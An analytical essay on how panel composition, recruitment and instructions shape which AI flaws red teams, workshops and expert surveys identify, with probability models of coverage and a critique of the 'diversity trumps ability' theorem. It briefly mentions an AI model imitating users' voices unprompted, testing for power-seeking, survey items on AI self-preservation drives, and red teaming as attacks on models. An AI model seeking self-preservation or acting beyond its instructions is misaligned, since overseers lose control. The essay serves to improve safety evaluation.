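# How panel composition and discussion structure affect which AI flaws are found

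## How groups search for flaws in AI systems

Companies, regulators and researchers who want to make an AI system safer usually start from a list of what could go wrong with it. The list may come from security engineers trying to make a chatbot misbehave, managers meeting with outside advisers, a project team filling in an assessment form, or a few hundred experts answering a questionnaire. If they leave a problem off, nobody measures or fixes it, at least until it has hurt someone. Who is on the panel, what its members hear before they start and how they talk to one another all affect what they list.

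### Flaws, hazards, harms and risks

A flaw is a property of an AI system, or of the way people use it, that can lead to harm. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and designed a common form. "Flaw" is their broadest term, and a flaw need not involve a malicious user or have hurt anyone yet. Flaws include security vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker can exploit, and a chatbot's tendency to give worse medical advice in one language than in another.

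If a chatbot sometimes invents drug doses, that tendency is a flaw. A patient asking it how much to take is a hazard, an event that could cause harm, and the poisoning that might follow is the harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. These meanings of hazard and risk follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI that over 100 experts helped to produce. Longpre and colleagues instead use "hazard" for the conditions that may lead to an incident, which is close to the meaning of "flaw" here.

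Risk identification means finding, recognising and describing what could go wrong. Analysis and evaluation come afterwards, when someone estimates how large each risk is and decides whether it is acceptable. JCU's *Module 3. Risk management process by life cycle phase*, part of a university textbook, gives the same order, following the international standard ISO 31000. Because identification includes description, a group that notices a problem but describes it as something else has not identified it.

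In practice, identifying risks overlaps with analysing and evaluating them. Bengio and colleagues list expert consultation under identification, but they put red teaming, impact assessments and the Delphi survey method under analysis and evaluation. Yet red teaming and impact assessments also involve a search, because a red team often finds failures that nobody had listed, and the writers of an impact assessment can only weigh the effects they have thought of.

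### Four settings

A red team deliberately tries to make a system fail. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the name comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Cybersecurity specialists borrowed the idea for staged attacks on computer systems, and AI developers borrowed it from them. AI red teamers mostly write prompts that might make a model give a harmful or false answer. They may be the developer's employees, contractors, crowdworkers or specialists in a subject such as medicine. They report their prompts and the failures they found, often with an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that worked. Some of these collections become standard tests. HarmBench, a 2024 dataset, contains about 2,400 test cases, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*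 (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026).

A risk workshop brings people together to list what could go wrong, sometimes before there is a system to test. The project team and its managers normally attend, along with invited specialists and, less often, users or members of communities the system will affect. They may talk freely or follow a technique such as threat modelling, in which they map how someone could exploit or misuse the system. Bengio and colleagues report that Meta runs such exercises to anticipate misuse of its models. A workshop usually produces a risk register, which gives each risk a priority, an owner and a plan for reducing it.

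An impact assessment is a written account of whom a system could affect and how, usually prepared by the organisation that builds or deploys it. The EU's AI Act requires certain organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assess their impact on fundamental rights. In 2020, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, introduced a lighter version by asking researchers to describe the possible misuse of their work and the consequences of its failure. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford read 35 of the resulting papers for *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020). Researchers often took "harm" to mean harm to a company or a mass disaster, and overlooked harm to individuals. One group wrote that a failure of its method would have no negative ethical or societal consequences. The sample is small and the statements are short, but they show that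 people can overlook harms when they alone consider how their own work might fail.

An expert survey can collect people's judgements without bringing them together. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025 to estimate how severe each of 24 risks might become within five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Among those who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies.

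The organisers of that survey gave the experts a list of 24 risks, all taken from an existing taxonomy that condensed 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Most of the search for risks had therefore happened years before, when those frameworks were written. Experts could not enter a number for a risk that fitted none of the 24 categories.

### From recruitment to the final list

Most searches follow the same steps. Someone recruits the panel, and someone writes the brief, which contains the instructions, the scope and any examples that members see before they start. The members then search, with or without a set procedure, and in most settings they discuss what they have found. Finally, someone decides what goes into the report and how prominently it appears.

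A flaw can be missed at any of these points, starting with recruitment. Even a careful effort gets an uneven response. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, directly or through other participants' nominations, and 163 completed the survey. Testers can also miss flaws because of the brief they are given. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming inside organisations, describes a subject specialist whom a government invited to test its chatbot and who received a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords. A tester who works through such a list will learn mostly how the chatbot handles those words.

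The same study describes what happened after one panel found a flaw. A red team testing weather-prediction software got in through a backdoor and paused the sensors that fed the AI system. The defending team had no way to fix the problem, and the testers were eventually ordered to stop. The panel understood the flaw, but any follow-up depended on people who had reasons not to want it.

The order of the steps limits what any later one can achieve. Imagine a system with 40 flaws. (The number is invented; in practice nobody knows the total.) A panel notices 24 of them, describes 18 of those correctly and carries nine into its report. The share of flaws that reaches the reader is the product of the shares that survive each stage:

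0.60 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.225

The first factor is the panel's coverage, the share of existing flaws that it finds. If the panel had a perfect method of scoring and ranking, it would keep every flaw it had described correctly. The last factor would rise to 1, and the report would contain 18 of the 40 flaws, or 45%. The other 22 would still be missing, because scoring cannot add flaws to the list or correct inaccurate descriptions.

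Risk management is repeated, so a user's complaint, an accident or a second panel may reveal a flaw that was missed. But that discovery comes from a new search, and by then a repair may cost far more. According to *Organization Matters*, developers have typically finished building before red teaming begins, so a finding that casts doubt on the basic design means extensive rework and a late release. Teams resist such findings more than they resist small ones.

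### One flaw, three ways to lose it

An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates a personal relationship. A user might talk to one for hours every evening, drift away from friends, try and fail to cut down, and panic when an update changes the chatbot's tone. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a taxonomy of the risks in such relationships, includes both compulsively returning to the AI and fearing its loss.

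Some users become emotionally dependent on chatbots, but how many is uncertain. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 posts about mental health from an online forum for users of Replika, a companion app. The posts showed patterns of emotional dependence, but their writers had chosen to post, so the posts cannot be used to estimate how common dependence is. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 700 million weekly users, that would be roughly a million people. Bengio and colleagues, who report this estimate, call the evidence on companion chatbots mixed. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness and dependence, while others find that chatbots relieve loneliness or have no measurable effect. Panel members could reasonably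 disagree about how much dependence matters, but they can only discuss it if someone has put it on the list of flaws.

Suppose three panels examine this chatbot. One is a red team of security engineers that spends a week trying to make it produce forbidden content. Nobody on the team raises the risk that users will become dependent on the chatbot, which grows over months of conversation and may not involve a single wrong reply. This scenario is invented, but there is some evidence that red teams overlook such risks. After interviewing 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues concluded that the practitioners' idea of risk leaves out context, the type of interaction and the particular user.

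Product managers in a workshop notice the user's long sessions and angry message about the update, but they file both under "user satisfaction", so the flaw is listed but misdefined. A team trying to raise satisfaction might make the chatbot warmer and its personality more constant, which could well deepen the user's attachment.

Even established terms can lead to this kind of mistake. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes documents from several companies under one heading, overreliance and unsafe use. Microsoft warns of users who accept incorrect or incomplete output, while SAP, the German software company, wants its systems not to encourage affection or empathy in users. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) separates these problems into task-based overreliance and emotional overdependence. A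 reviewer thinking only of Microsoft's meaning would check whether users catch the companion's factual errors, and might pass a chatbot that makes very few errors but encourages emotional dependence.

The remaining panel, a group of surveyed experts, lists dependence under its proper name but ranks it last, so no one acts on it and the flaw is dropped. Something similar may have happened in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, where "overreliance and unsafe use", a category that includes emotional dependence, came 8th of 24 when all the experts picked their top three concerns but 20th by estimated severity. The severity table had ten columns for harms such as deaths and injuries, financial loss and breaches of privacy, but none for psychological harm. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been weighing concerns that the table did not fully capture. They also note that only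 experts in a given risk rated its severity, and that risks outside people's own field may have seemed more striking to them. A low rank is a mistake when it results from the ranking method rather than the evidence.

The three losses also differ in how easily someone can discover them later. A dropped flaw is still on file, so a reader who disagrees with the ranking can reopen the question. A misdefined flaw is also on file, but its record is misleading. A missed flaw leaves no record to check, so a reader can't tell the report from one on a system that never had the flaw.

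### When a red team finds nothing

Bengio and colleagues write that the results of red teaming, including which risks are covered at all, can change significantly with who is on the team, what instructions its members receive, how many rounds of attack they make and what tools the model can use. They cite only one paper, by Weidinger and colleagues, for the effect of composition and instructions, so their support for this claim is narrower than the report's standing might suggest. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) also concluded from a set of case studies that the choice of team introduces biases. None of their cases involved a crowdsourced team with open-ended instructions and greater resources, so it is unclear what such a team would have found.

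Bengio and colleagues also warn that a red team's failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low. Bugs often escape detection, particularly when testers have limited access or resources. They cite a study of tools for red-teaming neural networks, which is only indirect evidence about panels of people, but the logic holds for any search. If a system has a 50% chance of having a certain flaw, and a team would find that flaw 20% of the time when it is present, then the chance that the flaw exists is still 44% after the team fails to find it. If the team would find it 90% of the time, the chance would fall to 9%.

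A reader therefore needs to know how likely the search was to find the flaw in question, and published results rarely include that. It is easy to judge when the instructions never covered the flaw, because, as *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) points out, an exercise cannot rule out harms outside its instructions. If the engineers testing the companion chatbot were told to look only for forbidden content, their clean report does not change the odds that the chatbot makes users dependent on it.

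## Why more reviewers of the same kind find few new flaws

A company that doubts its red team's finding of no flaws can hire more testers, but how much they add depends on whether they tend to notice flaws the original team tended to miss. If all the testers tend to miss the same flaws, even a large panel will leave a gap, and basic probability theory gives an idea of how large it can be.

### A model of coverage

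Call p_ij the probability that reviewer i finds flaw j. If the reviewers work alone, the panel misses a flaw only when every one of them happens to miss it, and the probability of that is the product of their separate probabilities of missing it. A panel of n reviewers therefore finds flaw j with probability

P_j = 1 − (1 − p_1j) × (1 − p_2j) × … × (1 − p_nj)

Expected coverage is the average of P_j over all the flaws. The sum of the P_j is the number of flaws the panel can expect to find.

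Imagine a medical chatbot with ten flaws. Six are technical, such as a loophole that exposes other patients' records. Four are social, such as a habit of phrasing warnings in a way that frightened patients misread. An engineer finds each technical flaw with probability 0.5 and each social flaw with probability 0.05. For a clinician the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4. (These are invented numbers, and real engineers and clinicians may differ less, or more.)

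Five engineers find a given technical flaw with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 0.97, and a given social flaw with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or 0.23. If there are six technical and four social flaws, they find about 6.7 on average. If clinicians replace two of the engineers, the probability of finding a given technical flaw falls slightly, to 1 − 0.5³ × 0.9², or 0.90, but the probability for a social flaw triples, to 1 − 0.95³ × 0.6², or 0.69. The mixed panel finds about 8.2 flaws on average.

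| Panel | Technical flaws found (of 6) | Social flaws found (of 4) | All flaws found (of 10) | Flaws found if all 10 were technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five engineers | 5.8 | 0.9 | 6.7 | 9.7 |
| Ten engineers | 6.0 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 10.0 |
| Three engineers, two clinicians | 5.4 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Five clinicians | 2.5 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

Doubling the number of engineers adds less than one to the number of flaws found, and an all-engineer panel would need sixteen members to find more flaws than the mixed panel of five. An engineer working alone finds 3.2 flaws on average, compared with 2.2 for a clinician. The clinician is the more useful addition only when the panel already has engineers. On a panel of four engineers, adding a clinician uncovers about 1.3 more flaws, compared with about 0.35 for a fifth engineer.

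The mixed panel's advantage also depends on how many of the flaws are social. If all ten are technical, it finds 9.0 of them and the five engineers find 9.7, because it replaces two engineers with reviewers who are poor at finding technical flaws. It is still slightly behind if one flaw in ten is social, and ahead if two are. Mixing professions therefore helps when the system has enough flaws that engineers rarely notice and the new reviewers do notice them. Replacing an engineer with a clinician who is no better at finding social flaws would make the panel worse.

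### Estimating how many flaws remain

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of flaws from the overlap between two searches. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish from a lake, mark them, put them back and later catch more. If few fish in the second catch have marks, the lake probably holds many fish they have never caught.

For flaws, let one panel find n1 and another n2, with m on both lists. The second panel found m of the n1 flaws that the other panel had found, so its rate of detection is roughly m / n1. If it detects all N flaws at that rate, then n2 = N × m / n1, which rearranges to

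N = n1 × n2 / m

If one panel finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with six in common, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16 different flaws, so about four remain.

This works if the flaws that one panel finds are no easier than average for the other to find. Two separate panels of five engineers don't meet that condition. Each finds about 6.7 of the chatbot's ten flaws, and about 5.8 appear on both lists, so the estimate is 6.7² / 5.8, or about 7.7. Together the panels have found 7.6 different flaws, so the company would conclude that the search was nearly complete, but 2.4 flaws remain, nearly all of them social. The lists overlap so much because the engineers share a weakness, and under this formula a large overlap makes the search look thorough.

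Comparing five engineers with five clinicians produces the opposite error. Flaws that are easy for one panel to find are hard for the other, so their lists overlap little and the estimate rises to about 12.8. An overestimate is probably the safer mistake for a company deciding whether to stop looking, though the company may pay to search for flaws that do not exist.

### What usability researchers found

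Usability researchers, who look for features of an interface that confuse people, have good data on how findings accumulate. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, analysed 11 studies. In five of them, experimenters watched users attempt tasks. In the other six, evaluators inspected an interface against a set of design principles, a method known as heuristic evaluation. They fitted the results with a formula for the number of problems that i people find:

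Found(i) = N × (1 − (1 − λ)^i)

Here N is the total number of problems and λ is the probability that an average person finds an average problem. The formula is the coverage formula with one probability in place of all the p_ij. Researchers had already used similar models with some success to decide when to stop testing software for bugs, and the curve fitted the usability data closely. On average, N was 41 and λ was 0.31. At those values, one evaluator finds about 13 problems, the fifth adds about three and the tenth adds about half a problem. Five evaluators together find 84% of the problems.

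That 84% assumes that all problems are equally easy to find, so it can overestimate how many flaws a red team will find. The engineers in the chatbot example have an average detection probability of 0.32, almost the same as in Nielsen and Landauer's work. Nielsen and Landauer's formula would predict that five such engineers find 8.5 of the ten flaws, but the expected number is 6.7. The formula's prediction is too high because the engineers keep finding the same technical flaws and rarely find the social ones, a difference that is lost in the average.

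Nielsen and Landauer acknowledged that problems differ in difficulty and that their model slightly underestimated the total for most interfaces. One of their cases, a telephone banking system, had three groups of evaluators:

- 31 people without usability training, who each found 22% of the known problems on average
- 19 usability specialists, who each found 41%
- 14 people who specialised both in usability and in that type of interface, who each found 60%

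The system had 16 known problems. The model gave the right total when fitted to either group of specialists, but gave 12 when fitted to the untrained group. At their rate of detection, 15 untrained evaluators would have found 97% of those 12 problems, so a manager following their results would have seen few new problems by then and might well have stopped. This is the same error as in the example of the two engineering panels, but with real people. When two people each find n problems and share m of them, Nielsen and Landauer's method gives a total of n² / m, which is the same as the capture-recapture estimate.

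Such an estimate becomes more stable as more people contribute data. Across the studies, the standard deviation of the estimated total was 9% of the observed total with six people and 5% with ten. But if all ten people tend to miss the same flaws, the estimate can be stable and still too low.

A simpler sign that problems remain undiscovered is the number that only one person has found. In a test of an office software suite, 15 users found 145 problems, 76 of which only one user encountered. Nielsen and Landauer took this as a sign that more users would have revealed more problems, and their model estimated the total at 166. A red team can make the same count if it records who found each flaw before merging the lists. A low count is weaker evidence that few flaws remain, since it may only mean that the testers think alike.

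### How little evaluators agree

Different users might run into different problems, so some of the variation in these studies could come from the users rather than the evaluators. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, removed that possibility by giving four evaluators the same videotapes of four test sessions. The evaluators worked individually and listed 93 different problems in total. Only 20% of these were on all four lists, and 46% were on just one. The evaluators agreed more on severe problems, but still only 41% of those were on all four lists, and 22% were on just one.

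*The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) later reviewed 11 studies of evaluators' tendency to find different problems in the same interface with the same method. Average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Both novices and experienced evaluators disagreed, on both simple and complex systems, even when they followed strict procedures. Agreement tends to be lower still when evaluators also choose their own tasks, users and methods. It then averages about 17%, according to *Is What You See What You Get?*, an article by the user-research firm MeasuringU.

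Low agreement can come from chance alone, so these results don't necessarily contradict the idea that similar reviewers find the same things. Suppose two evaluators have identical skills and each has a 31% chance of noticing any given problem. Together they will find about 52% of the problems, including about 10% that both find, so they agree on about 18% of what they find. That is about as low as the agreement between evaluators working under quite different conditions.

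Chance doesn't fully explain the results of the videotape study, however. If each evaluator had a 50% chance of spotting each problem, about 7% of the listed problems would have been found by all four evaluators and 27% by only one. The actual figures were 20% and 46%, and no single probability produces both. Some problems must have been far easier to notice than others.

Adding reviewers of the same kind makes a panel less likely to miss a flaw by chance, which is why Hertzum and Jacobsen recommend using several evaluators and why nobody should rely on a single red-teamer. The first few additions may help a lot. But when each reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing a flaw, even a panel of ten will miss it 60% of the time.

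Hertzum and Jacobsen also blame vague criteria for what counts as a problem, which lead evaluators to accept almost anything. Some findings that only one evaluator reported may therefore be false alarms. The coverage formula counts only real flaws, so it leaves out the work of checking false alarms, which grows with every list a panel adds.

### The claim that diversity trumps ability

In the chatbot example, a mixed panel beats a panel of individually better reviewers because of the numbers chosen. Hong and Page (2004) claimed in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* to have found general conditions under which this happens, and summed up their result as "diversity trumps ability". By diversity they meant differences in how people represent a problem and search for answers, which may or may not go with differences in gender, nationality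 or age.

Their problem solvers look for the best of many possible solutions, such as the most efficient design for an engine. Each starts from some solution, tries to improve it by a personal method and stops when that method yields nothing better. In a group, another member can carry on from there, so the group stops only at a solution where every member is stuck. The theorem has these premises:

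1. A solver never finishes with a worse solution than it started with, and gets no further by repeating its search from the place where it stopped.
2. The problem is difficult, so no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
3. The solvers are diverse. For any solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool would move on from it.
4. One solver has a higher average score than all the others.
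5. The organiser draws solvers at random from a fixed pool and can draw the same one repeatedly.

Hong and Page proved that, under these conditions and for some group sizes, a random group beats an equally large group of the top scorers from a larger random draw. As the random group grows, it becomes practically certain to include, for any inferior solution, someone who can improve on it, so the group reaches the best solution. As the larger draw grows, it includes more copies of the best solver, until the top scorers are all copies of that solver. Copies get stuck in the same places, so together they do no better than one alone, and by the second premise that solver sometimes fails. Hong and Page write that the top scorers are exact copies only in the simplified version of their proof, and are similar in a more general version.

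They also ran a simulation with 2,000 solutions arranged in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver used a list of three step lengths between 1 and 12 to look for higher values further round the circle. Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers averaged 92.6 and groups of ten random solvers averaged 94.5. With twenty members, the gap halved because the larger group of best solvers was more varied.

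### Thompson's objections and the replies

Page later wrote in a book that the claim was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem can fail when two solutions are equally good, because one solver may move from the first to the second and another may move back. Both moves satisfy the diversity premise, but neither improves the solution, so the group never reaches the best one. Adding a premise that no two solutions have the same value repairs the proof.

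The result's triviality is harder to repair. The premises already imply that all the solvers together always succeed, that the best one alone sometimes fails, and that copies of the best one do no better than the original. Thompson illustrates this with six solvers and a die, where each roll picks a solver. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick all six at least once. The best fifty picks from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly all be the same solver. The first group unsurprisingly does better, since it contains the whole pool and the second contains only one member of it. An employer can't hire fifty copies of an applicant, so the result doesn't help with choosing whom to hire.

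Thompson also denied that the theorem explains the simulation. The theorem's diversity premise rules out all the solvers getting stuck at the same inferior solution, but this can happen in the simulation. When Thompson reran the simulation, groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median random group. Thompson concluded that the random groups succeeded because of randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve search methods.

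Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), called Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but found considerable value in the point about randomness. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues noted that Page had already added a premise to handle ties, and they reproduced the original simulation result, with random groups of nine winning in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. They then built groups whose members covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these beat the random groups. Hong and Page's measure of diversity compares solvers' lists position by position, so two solvers with the same three step lengths in a different order can count as completely different. Thompson's "diverse" groups could therefore contain many repeated step lengths. Singer defends the same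 conclusion in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), and the reply's approach of measuring diversity by what a group can do seems right.

Grim and colleagues also found limits that Thompson had not raised. In the original simulation, neighbouring solutions had unrelated values, so a solver's success on one problem did not predict its success on the next, and the "best" solvers were mostly lucky. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring values more alike, success on one problem began to predict success on others, as it should for real experts, and groups of top scorers overtook the random groups. Their lead was small (0.760 against 0.756 in one setting). It disappeared when solvers could use a wider range of step lengths, and often when members searched simultaneously instead of taking turns. Small groups did relatively better with top scorers and large groups with random members,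 but mixed groups often did better than either.

So many settings can reverse the result that an organisation can't use the simulation to decide which group to choose. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication by other researchers, accepts that diversity may sometimes beat ability but finds no reliable evidence in Hong and Page's models of when it does.

### What carries over to flaw-finding

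A panel looking for flaws has an easier task than Hong and Page's solvers in one respect, because it can combine everyone's lists instead of agreeing on a single best answer. In both tasks, a group fails only where all its members fail. The coverage formula expresses this directly for flaws, without requiring an unlimited supply of copies or a guarantee that somebody can always make progress. That guarantee would be dangerous to assume about an AI system, which may have flaws that nobody on any available panel would notice.

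Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem does not literally apply in realistic cases but draws from it a mechanism called "baton-passing", in which one person takes over where another is stuck. A clinician might notice that a chatbot gives odd advice about one drug, and an engineer might trace this to a fault that affects its advice about hundreds of others. The coverage formula assumes that reviewers work alone, so it leaves out both gains like this and the losses that can occur when people influence one another.

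Hong and Page's remark that a person's value depends on who else is working on the problem also holds despite the criticism. Someone recruiting a fifth reviewer should ask which flaws the other four would probably miss, and whether the candidate would find them. Ranking candidates by how many flaws each finds alone would have filled the chatbot panel with engineers. Choosing people only because they differ could work just as badly if their differences are unrelated to the flaws.

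To choose well, a recruiter would need at least rough values for the p_ij, and there is little evidence for estimating them. In *The Role of Diversity in Cybersecurity Risk Analysis*, Tuma and Van Der Lee (2022) planned experiments on who finds which security threats in a software design. They knew of no earlier work that had tested how diversity affects the analysis of technical systems. They did cite studies in which novices reported disproportionately many threats of three types (tampering, denial of service and disclosure of information), while experts' lists were more balanced. Adding more such novices to a panel would probably produce a longer list of the same three types of threat.

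## How recruitment and professional background affect what is noticed

A panel's organisers rarely know which flaws a candidate would notice, so they choose people by what they can see, such as their job, publications or willingness to take part. Clinicians know different things from engineers and so may notice different flaws, as in the medical chatbot example. The clinicians who agree to test a chatbot may also notice different flaws from other clinicians, perhaps because they already worry about AI or are keen on it.

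The second effect, self-selection, can be large. Suppose 20% of a profession worries about a certain kind of flaw. If 30% of the worried people accept an invitation and 5% of the others do, then 10% of the profession accepts, and 60% of those who accept are worried. An organiser who saw only the panel would conclude that most of the profession shares the worry. Correcting this requires a different way of finding people, whereas a gap in the profession's knowledge requires recruiting from another profession.

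### Routes onto a panel

Invitation lists favour people who are already visible. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) A list like this reaches few engineers who build products but never publish.

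Organisers often find additional participants through referrals, as in the 272-expert Delphi survey. People tend to recommend people they know, who may think as they do. *Organization Matters* recruited its 17 interviewees in China through social networks and by asking the first ones to suggest others. Fifteen were men, their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. The sample can't show whether red teamers in China are typically this young and inexperienced or whether the interviewees suggested people like themselves.

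Other panels, such as public challenges and bounty schemes that pay for each flaw, are open to anyone. Bounties reward flaws that can be demonstrated quickly, so testers have little reason to look for emotional dependence that takes months to develop. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) draws on case studies by Feffer and colleagues to argue that crowdworkers test for the easiest vulnerabilities, while the experts who join them come mostly from universities and AI companies.

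A company's own staff know the system best and are the easiest to recruit. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) recommend internal teams for early testing and for cases where intellectual property or legal problems make outside testers impractical. But employees who notice a flaw may hesitate to report it. *Organization Matters* cites research by Ali and colleagues on how raising ethical concerns can become a personal liability for staff. Ahmad and colleagues value outside experts partly for reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest.

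Even when a company invites outsiders, its staff usually decide which subjects need testing. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously and seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. Even with sensible priorities like these, a company has no reason to recruit someone who would recognise a kind of flaw it doesn't expect. But Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside testers can broaden the range of subjects once they start. Red teamers testing GPT-4o's speech feature, for instance, found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked to.

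Confidentiality terms probably also affect who joins the panel. An academic who needs to publish, or a campaigner who wants to speak in public, has more reason to refuse them than a consultant does. There seem to be no data on who refuses, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### What developers write about their own models

The largest comparison of what different groups report uses documents rather than panels. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A model card describes a model and often its limitations.

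Very few of the cards discussed risks in any depth. Rao and colleagues searched for sections on topics like risks, bias, limitations and misuse, and found them in 64,116 cards, or 14%. About 85% of these had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the default template unchanged. The other 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, mentioned risks 37,401 times, but many had copied their text from other cards. Removing the copies left 2,672 cards. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the risks from these and merged similar entries by hand, which gave 2,863 different risks.

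They then sorted the developers' risks into seven categories and compared them with two other collections. The MIT Risk Repository held 967 risks from 43 frameworks, written mostly by researchers. The AI Incident Database held 869 cases of harm or failure, drawn from news reports.

| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | about 40% with the next row | 27% |
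| System failures and limitations | 37% | see row above | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Bias and technical failure take up a much larger share of developers' writing than of the incidents, while malicious use takes up a much smaller share and privacy a smaller one. Researchers write far more about social and economic harm, overreliance and privacy than their share of the incidents would suggest, and about half as much about misinformation. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use and misinformation. The figures only partly support this, because the share of researchers' writing on malicious use is not far below its share of the incidents, and the share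 of developers' writing on misinformation is close to its share of the incidents.

However, the incidents are a poor standard for judging either group. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that news outlets report a deepfake scam more readily than a slow loss of jobs, so researchers may be right to write about slow harms. The three collections also cover different things. Each model card describes one model, and 62% of the models were language models, while the incidents include a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray. The developer of a program that sorts text by topic has no reason to warn about deepfakes. Because the figures are shares, a group that writes more about one risk will also seem to care less about the others.

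Copying also complicates the comparison. Rao and colleagues counted all 37,401 mentions, including copies, so a popular card could count many times. Yet they give nearly the same shares for the 2,863 different risks. Either copying made little difference, or the paper uses one set of figures for both counts.

Rao and colleagues call the developers' silence about malicious use a blind spot, which assumes that developers publish what they notice. Most developers published nothing, and it is unlikely that they all thought their models had no flaws. Some may have lacked the time or seen no benefit in filling in the form. Others may have known of a risk but left it out for fear of bad publicity, which *Organization Matters* mentions as a reason organisations keep red-teaming results private. A developer who writes under a heading such as "bias" or "limitations" will also tend to list biases and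 limitations.

So the cards are good evidence of what a reader can learn from developers, but only weak evidence of what developers would notice on a panel. A researcher could find out what developers notice by asking them in private to list the risks of a model they had published, then comparing their answers with the model's card.

### Familiarity with safety research

Field's survey had 111 respondents. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated how well they knew several concepts and how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

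One concept in the survey was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The survey's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but familiarity statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (a correlation of −0.23).

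Another concept, scalable oversight, refers to ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some experts doubt the risks because they have not read the research. People who already worry about AI may also have more reason to read about it, or something else, such as working among safety researchers, could produce both the knowledge and the worry. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured familiarity and opinion at the same time.

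Recruitment could also have produced part of the pattern. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge during which Field carried out the project. There were very few of them, probably seven, since each of their nine average scores is a multiple of one-seventh. If the experts keenest to reply were worried ones who knew the research and sceptics who didn't, the survey would show a link between knowledge and worry that was weaker or absent among experts in general.

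In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. None had a statistically significant effect on opinions. But only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect a small change. Reading a short passage is also a poor substitute for knowing a subject. The result is weak evidence against the idea that learning about safety research changes minds.

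The survey is also limited as evidence about panels, because Field supplied the nine statements. It shows how experts judge a risk once someone has named it, but not whether they would have thought of it themselves. About half of respondents agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, though most barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". Some people can evidently recognise a problem without knowing the literature on it, which may be enough if another panel member raises it.

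### The missing comparison of professions

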